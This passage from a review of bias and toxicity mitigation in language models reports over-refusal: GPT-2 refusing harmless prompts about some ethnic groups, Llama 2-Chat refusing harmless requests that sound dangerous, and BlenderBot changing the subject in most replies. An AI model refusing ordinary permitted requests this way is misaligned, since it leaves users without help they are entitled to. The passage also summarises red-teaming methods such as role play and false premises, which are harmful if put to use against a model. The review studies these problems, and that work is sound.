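The researchers then put each of the 50 identity terms into each of 50 XSTest questions about discrimination, which gave 2,500 prompts. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of the harmless prompts naming African Americans and 88% of those naming Hispanic people, compared with 30% for young people and 20% for older people. Without the identity terms in its training data, it refused harmless prompts about almost every group less often.

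These rates are a poor measure of caution because they count any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", including failures to understand the question, which the dataset had also rewarded. The difference between groups remains, however. A user who gets no answer to an innocent question about African Americans receives worse service than one who gets an answer to the same question about older people, and neither can tell because each sees only one reply.

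### Changing a distribution

The 2,500 prompts are an example of paired testing, in which the tester changes only the group and compares the replies. Red teamers can look for differing treatment in the same way, as Perez and colleagues did when they put thousands of group names into the same questions. A single insult proves that a chatbot can insult people, but showing differing treatment requires comparing sets of replies, which takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between Hofmann's conviction rates, a tester would need about 800 independent replies for each dialect.

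Counterfactual data augmentation uses the same idea in training. The developer copies each text that mentions a group, swaps the group in the copy, and trains on both versions. If a corpus has 92 pages about female nurses and 8 about male ones, the copies bring the total to 100 of each. Deleting pages about women would also balance the corpus, but would leave only 16 of the original 100 pages. Repeating the pages about men 11 or 12 times would avoid that loss, but would make the model memorize those few pages.

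Swapping demographic terms works best for pronouns. Some other swaps make a text false, for example by changing who won an election, and a page about Ramadan doesn't make sense if "Muslim" becomes "Christian". Dialect is harder still, because a developer has to translate the whole text.

Developers can also augment preference data with copies that name a different group in the prompt and both replies but keep the rater's choice. The reward model then learns from the same preference for every group, so the group's name no longer predicts a refusal. For the Anthropic dataset, this might keep useful examples that deletion removed. Removing prompts with identity terms cut GPT-2's refusals of harmless questions by about ten percentage points, but it also cut refusals of harmful ones by twelve. Chehbouni and colleagues did not test augmentation, and they warn that their filtered dataset was an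 experiment, not an improved version.

A more direct method specifies the share itself. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, look for the model that meets a target, such as mentioning women in half its texts, while diverging as little as possible from the original. If $a(x)$ is the original model's probability for a text and $\phi(x)$ is 1 when the text has the chosen feature and 0 otherwise, the solution is

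$$p(x) \propto a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$$

This has the same form as the best solution of the RLHF objective, with $\lambda\phi$ in place of $r/\beta$. But the developer calculates $\lambda$ from the model's output instead of relying on raters, by drawing samples from the original model and finding the $\lambda$ that gives the reweighted samples the target share. The developer then trains a new model to match the reweighted distribution. For the nurse sentence, with $\phi = 1$ for "she" and a target of one half, $\lambda$ is −2.44.

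Khalifa and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 and report that it shows potential for reducing bias. The developer still has to choose the feature carefully, because a model could meet a target of mentioning women in half its stories by making every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man. The target therefore has to apply to each occupation separately.

Sun and colleagues made race more explicit in a model's activations, which seems the opposite of removing identity terms. They recorded the smaller tuned Llama 3's activations for "black" and "white" in a prompt that was clearly about race, then inserted them while the model did the word association task. The share of biased associations fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and inserting the activations in early layers worked best. The model remained strongly biased, but the reduction suggests that training a model to ignore groups altogether could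 make it more biased.

Attempts to correct one imbalance can also produce another. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had language models write stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) describes a study by Spillner in which ChatGPT overrepresented women in jobs stereotypically held by women, but also in some stereotypically held by men. It suggests that efforts to avoid bias may have caused the second result.

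### What bias tests can and cannot establish

Bias benchmarks often disagree, which makes it hard to tell whether an intervention has worked. Unlike the study of occupations, *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that stories from every model it tested contained more male than female cues (0.61 to 0.39 on average). Both results may be right, because a story can have a female lead and still contain mostly male cues. But a developer who used only one of these tests could correct the model in the wrong direction. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a similar problem in reward models, where the ranking changed with the dataset.

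Critics also doubt that the tests predict decisions. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found little correlation between biases in a model's internal representations and its behaviour. In their own study, each extra point of word association bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. However, GPT-4 did the two tasks one after the other in the same prompt, and the decisions closely mirrored the word lists, so the model may have stayed consistent with what it had just written. The result is stronger evidence that a word test predicts similar decisions than that it predicts how a model would screen real applications.

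The hardest objection is that some group differences are accurate or useful. *AI biases as asymmetries* points out that language models depend on learning uneven patterns of word use, and Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues do not want a model with no associations, because it could not detect a stereotype. If 92% of nurses in some country are women, a model that writes "she" for 92% of nurses there is accurate. A developer might reasonably aim for that figure, an even split, or something in between, and no benchmark can determine which target is right.

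A model that is accurate about a group can still produce exaggerated output. Developers often lower a setting called temperature, which makes a model favour its likelier words. If a model gives odds of 11.5 to 1 for "she" over "he" when describing a nurse, and the continuations differ only in that pronoun, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 132 to 1. Male nurses then fall from 8% of the output to under 1%. Accuracy about a group also doesn't justify assumptions about one person. A translation that turns a particular male nurse into a woman is wrong even though most nurses are women.

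The objection is weakest when two inputs differ in nothing relevant to the decision. People can argue about whether a nurse in a story should be male or female, but when a defendant's statement means the same thing in both dialects, no fact about the case could make a higher conviction rate for one dialect accurate.

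## How complete systems have combined the methods

Most of the experiments described so far changed one part of training and measured the result. Developers building a complete chatbot have to choose a corpus, a set of attacks and a tuning method together, and they usually publish scores only for the final product. Their reports therefore show what they chose and how far toxicity fell, but seldom which choice was responsible.

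### Several methods on one chatbot, before RLHF was common

Researchers at Facebook ran the first broad comparison. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, worked mainly with BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot pretrained on Reddit discussions and fine-tuned on friendly conversations between crowdworkers. (The lead author is Jing Xu, not the Xu who led the 2021 study of detoxification and minority dialects.) They used no preference tuning. Their main methods were:

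- filtering the Reddit corpus before pretraining
- having people attack chatbots, then training a safety classifier on the conversations
- running a safety classifier alongside the chatbot, which changed the subject if the classifier flagged the user's message or its own reply
- building that habit into the chatbot, by replacing the reply with a change of subject wherever a classifier flagged an exchange in the training data

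They tested filtering on smaller models with 400 million parameters. One filter removed each exchange in which a classifier flagged either the message or the reply, which left 70% of the corpus. The other removed everything by authors who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, which left 30%. When the models replied to Reddit messages, a classifier flagged 15.9% of the unfiltered model's replies, compared with 5.8% after filtering by exchange and 11.1% after filtering by author. Filtering by author was less effective even though it removed more text, because it kept the abusive posts of the many people who are usually polite but occasionally abusive.

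After fine-tuning on the friendly conversations, the two filtered models scored about the same, at 6.8% and 6.4%. The researchers don't report results for an unfiltered model of that size with the same fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the filters' benefit remained. The full-sized BlenderBot, which was trained on an unfiltered corpus and then fine-tuned the same way, scored 10.0%.

Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with several chatbots and tried to draw offensive replies. They marked each reply as safe or unsafe and estimated how many people would object to it, and three other people checked the labels. The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset contains 5,784 of these conversations, with about 79,000 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those.

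Workers often began by swearing at the chatbot, which taught the researchers little because existing classifiers already detected profanity. The researchers then gave workers new instructions that suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects. After this change, workers wrote fewer offensive messages and the chatbots gave more offensive replies. Each further message in a conversation raised the odds of an offensive reply by about 15%, apparently because workers were learning that chatbot's weaknesses.

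The table compares ordinary and adversarial conversation. For ordinary conversation, a classifier scored replies to Reddit messages. For adversarial conversation, people judged replies in 180 attack conversations that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Version of the chatbot | Ordinary messages: replies flagged | Attacks: replies judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on Reddit only | 19.3% | 57.2% |
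| BlenderBot (with friendly fine-tuning) | 10.0% | 55.0% |
| BlenderBot with built-in changes of subject | 0.9% | 75.6% |
| BlenderBot with a separate classifier | – | 87.2% |
| The same, with the classifier also trained on attacks against chatbots | – | 94.4% |

Friendly fine-tuning halved the share of flagged replies in ordinary conversation but did not reduce it when users attacked the chatbot. A developer who tested only ordinary conversation would have thought the chatbot much safer than it was.

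The built-in version's 0.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because that chatbot changed the subject in 66% of its replies to Reddit messages. It did not do so in ordinary conversations with crowdworkers, who found it about as engaging as the original.

Training the classifier on attacks raised the share of acceptable replies from 87.2% to 94.4%, a difference of 13 conversations out of 180. The test conversations came from the same collection as the training data, so the gain against unfamiliar attackers might be smaller. In ordinary conversation, the chatbot with the attack-trained classifier changed the subject in 0.3% of replies, compared with 2.6% for the other chatbot, so attack data does not have to cause over-refusal, at least when a developer uses it to train a detector.

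Xu and colleagues did not run the attack test on either filtered model. They expected filtered models to do badly on it, since a chatbot trained without examples of abuse may respond to it poorly or even copy it. The closest evidence comes from DialoGPT, another chatbot they tested, whose developers had removed offensive forums from its training data. People judged 53% to 62% of its replies to attacks acceptable, depending on a setting for reply length, about the same as for BlenderBot. The two chatbots differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether filtering makes a chatbot respond worse to attacks.

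The researchers also labelled training replies by whether they contained male or female words, then asked the chatbot for replies with neither. In its replies to Reddit messages, the share containing male words fell from 10.4% to 4.4%, and the share containing female words fell from 2.7% to 1.5%. The chatbot became somewhat more balanced, but it also mentioned women less often. Flagged replies fell by almost half, while resistance to attack stayed at about 55%.

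### LaMDA's labelled attacks

Google's LaMDA is a 137-billion-parameter model that serves as both chatbot and safety classifier. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) collected 8,000 conversations for its safety training. Some were ordinary, some dealt with sensitive topics, and some were deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe replies. Three raters checked each reply against a list of rules, and a reply counted as safe only if, for every rule, at least two raters found no violation.

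The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these labels as well as to write replies. To answer a user, it writes several candidates, discards any that it predicts are unsafe, and picks the one with the highest value of

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Without the last two terms, the formula would favour empty remarks such as "I don't know", which make sense in reply to almost any question.

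LaMDA's developers also used these predictions to filter data after pretraining. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining corpus, kept the 800,000 that seemed safe and of good quality, and fine-tuned the model on them. Filtering at this stage avoids a second pretraining run, as does the InstructGPT paper's suggestion to filter only the text mixed in during RLHF. However, it cannot stop the model from learning abuse, because pretraining already included the unfiltered dialogue.

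Larger base models were hardly safer than small ones on 1,458 dialogue turns from attacks kept out of training. Fine-tuning made them much safer, though still less safe than crowdworkers who had been asked to reply safely. The improvement was large for so little labelled data, which amounted to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data. However, the comparison combines discarding unsafe candidate replies with fine-tuning on selected dialogue, so it does not show how much each contributed. The safety score also covers medical advice, financial advice and misinformation, so it could rise without a drop in insults.

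Thoppilan and colleagues describe the attackers in one passage as expert analysts and elsewhere as a mixture of employees, volunteers and crowdworkers. Most of the attackers found common faults but not rare ones. If a fault appears in one attack conversation out of 10,000, there would have been a 45% chance of never seeing it in the 8,000 conversations, even if all of them had been attacks. A service that received a million attack conversations would produce the fault about 100 times.

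Rules applied to single replies did little to address social bias. LaMDA's developers warn that the model might rarely mention women as chief executives when discussing management, even if no individual reply broke a rule.

### Llama 2's unfiltered corpus

Meta decided against a toxicity filter for Llama 2. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company excluded some sites with a lot of personal information. It did no other filtering because it wanted to make the model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, reduce the risk of accidentally removing text about some demographic groups, and need fewer examples for safety tuning.

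The filtering experiments of Longpre, Welbl and their colleagues support the first two reasons well. The third had little support at the time. Meta cited three studies, by Welbl, Korbak, Xu and their colleagues, but none of them applied preference tuning to a filtered model. Meta also reported observing that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer safety examples, but it gave no figures. The 4chan experiments published two years later fit Meta's reasoning better than any of the studies it cited.

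Meta did measure the toxicity of the corpus. A classifier gave 0.2% of English documents a score of 0.5 or more, which suggests there was little to filter, although averaging the scores of each document's lines could hide abuse. A page with ten lines scored 1 and 90 scored 0 would score only 0.1. Meta also found that, among documents with gendered pronouns, 51% contained "he" or a related form and 28% contained "she" or a related form.

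Meta's base models produced toxic text for 21% to 26% of ToxiGen prompts. Meta suspected that the lack of filtering was one reason these models did no better than other developers' models. The comparison can't confirm this, because scores can differ widely even between models from the same developer. Two Falcon models, whose developers had filtered web pages by URL, scored 14.5% and 23.4%.

### How Llama 2 used its attacks

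Meta instead relied on tuning. Its annotators worked from lists of dangerous subjects and styles of attack, such as role play, false premises and deliberate misspelling. Their attacks entered training in four ways:

1. Annotators wrote safe replies to their own attacks, and Meta used them for supervised fine-tuning. It stopped after a few thousand, because the model's safe replies were often more detailed than the annotators'.
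2. Annotators wrote more attacks and picked the safest of several replies. These choices trained a safety reward model, separate from the one for helpfulness.
3. The attacks became prompts for reinforcement learning.
4. The model answered attacks with an added instruction to be safe, and then trained on its answers with the instruction removed. This sometimes made good replies vaguer, so Meta kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

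Meta's red teams supplied further training data. They noted an intermediate stage in which the model would call some content inappropriate and then provide it anyway, so it had evidently learned to identify such content before it learned to withhold it.

For reinforcement learning, Meta combined the two reward models with a switch:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

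Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score. On Meta's test set, a threshold of 0.15 flagged 55% of unsafe replies, and 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe. The tag adds a second safeguard for prompts already known to be risky.

Helpfulness does not count on a tagged prompt, so whether a careful answer beats a bare refusal depends entirely on which kind of reply the annotators considered safest. Their guidelines favoured replies that deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and offer further information where possible, which should have helped careful answers. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, had picked the more harmful reply.

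Two of Meta's experiments come close to isolating the effect of the attacks. The first compared two versions of the model, one trained with adversarial prompts during RLHF and one trained without them. The version trained with them scored higher on safety, especially on the prompts where the other had scored worst, and no lower on helpfulness. The second experiment kept the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples. Safety scores rose with each increase, while average helpfulness stayed the same.

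Both experiments used Meta's own reward models for scoring, the same kind the chatbot had been trained to score well on. Neither compared attacks with an equal number of ordinary safety examples. In the second experiment, more safety data also led to more refusals of harmless requests, although with the full amount of safety data these were still only about 0.05% of replies on the helpfulness test. They were much more common on 210 prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

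Red teamers also found the model harder to break as the rounds went on. For the 7-billion-parameter version, successful attacks fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. This measure is useful because people can change their approach when an attack fails, but the rate would also fall if the red teamers ran out of ideas.

### Before and after tuning

Toxicity on ToxiGen almost disappeared after tuning. The table gives the percentage of toxic output that Meta measured for its own models and two competitors. The tuned versions are Llama 2-Chat, Falcon-instruct and MPT-instruct.

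| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 21.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 26.10 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2, 34 billion | 21.19 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 24.60 | 0.01 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 14.53 | 7.89 |
| MPT, 7 billion | 22.32 | 16.33 |

The fall from 24.60% to 0.01% shows that a developer can reach a very low score on a standard test without filtering the corpus. It doesn't measure the effect of RLHF alone, because the tuned models also went through supervised training and the other steps. It also doesn't show that Llama 2-Chat could discuss the groups named in the prompts sensibly, because a refusal counts as harmless. The 70-billion-parameter model refused many harmless questions in Röttger and colleagues' independent test.

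Meta's human ratings show the same problem with safety scores. On about 2,000 adversarial prompts, Falcon and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat both broke the safety guidelines about 4% of the time. Falcon's replies were usually only a sentence or two long, which made violations less likely but also made the replies less helpful.

There is much less evidence on bias. Meta used BOLD, a test of whether a model writes more positively about some groups than others, and reports that tuning made the text more positive about many of them. But text can become more positive overall while the gaps between groups stay as wide as before. Anthropic's early RLHF models also became more positive overall but kept their gender biases, and Sun and colleagues later found that tuning increased some of Llama 3's biased associations.

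Outsiders can make such checks only when a developer releases enough to work with. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), an independent study of Llama 2's safeguards, also considered Claude 2 and GPT-4 but chose Llama 2-Chat because it was the only one of the three that was both open and documented well enough.

### Olmo's open corpus

Meta published Llama 2's weights but not its corpus, so nobody outside the company can filter that corpus and retrain the model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, released with their full training data, code, recipes and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. This openness makes independent experiments such as the 4chan study practical.

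Its successor has a corpus of about six trillion tokens, three-quarters of them from web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) sets out how the developers prepared those pages:

1. They removed pages from a list of web addresses known for spam or adult content.
2. They removed pages that were too short, too long, repetitive, full of symbols or not in English. Together with the address list, this cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.
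3. They removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion.
4. They sorted the rest into 24 topics, one of which is adult content, and 20 levels of quality within each topic.
5. They trained many small models on different mixtures of topics, and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of benchmark tasks.

None of these steps scores a page for toxicity. The address list will remove much pornography, but a hateful post on an ordinary site can pass every step. The final mixture depends on what helps with benchmark tasks, so abusive text becomes rarer only if it happens to be low-quality or on an unhelpful topic. Relying on this is risky, because Longpre and colleagues found that a quality filter made their models more toxic.

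The developers of Apertus, by contrast, did filter with toxicity classifiers. Many other developers disclose too little about their filters to allow a comparison.

The audit by Minder and colleagues gives only a rough idea of what remains in Olmo 3's corpus, because most of the documents their classifier flagged as severe were benign. *Olmo 3* shows that a developer can now document a corpus in great detail, down to the number of pages each step removed, without establishing how much abusive text the model was trained on.

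### Comparisons that would separate the methods

None of these projects tested a filtered and an unfiltered model, each with and without attack data. The Facebook team used both methods but never ran the attack test on its filtered models. Meta varied the attacks but had no filtered version of Llama 2. The ablations in *WildTeaming at Scale* separate the effects of different kinds of safety examples, but all start from the same base model.

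A developer could separate the effects of the two methods by pretraining one model on a corpus filtered for toxicity and another on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random. Each base model would then go through two separate RLHF runs, one with safety comparisons from attacks and the other with an equal number from ordinary conversations. Testing the base models before tuning would also show how much RLHF contributed.

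Suppose the four tuned models insulted people at these rates under new attacks:

| | Ordinary safety comparisons | Comparisons from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text removed at random | 8% | 2% |
| Toxic text removed | 4% | 1.5% |

Filtering alone divides the odds of an insult by 2.1, and attack data alone divides them by 4.3. If the effects multiplied, as the simple odds formula predicts, using both would divide the odds by 8.9 and bring the rate just below 1%. The hypothetical result of 1.5% would mean each method made the other less effective, although using both still gave the lowest rate of the four.

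An 80% chance of detecting that shortfall would require about 6,300 independent replies from each model, while the Facebook team's attack test had 180. Automated attackers could supply the prompts, but people would have to check a sample of the scores, since a classifier's errors could easily exceed a difference of half a percentage point.

Testers could use the same four models to answer most of the other open questions. They could measure how well each model recognises abuse, how often it refuses harmless questions about different groups, whether it treats two dialects alike, and how much toxicity returns after further fine-tuning. If they measured only how often the chatbot produces insults, they would not notice when a filter made it politer but worse at explaining a slur.

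A researcher could run a version of the experiment with less compute by starting from one of Olmo's intermediate checkpoints and filtering only the remaining pretraining data. This would probably underestimate the benefit of filtering, since Rathi and Radford's medical filter worked much less well when it started partway through training.
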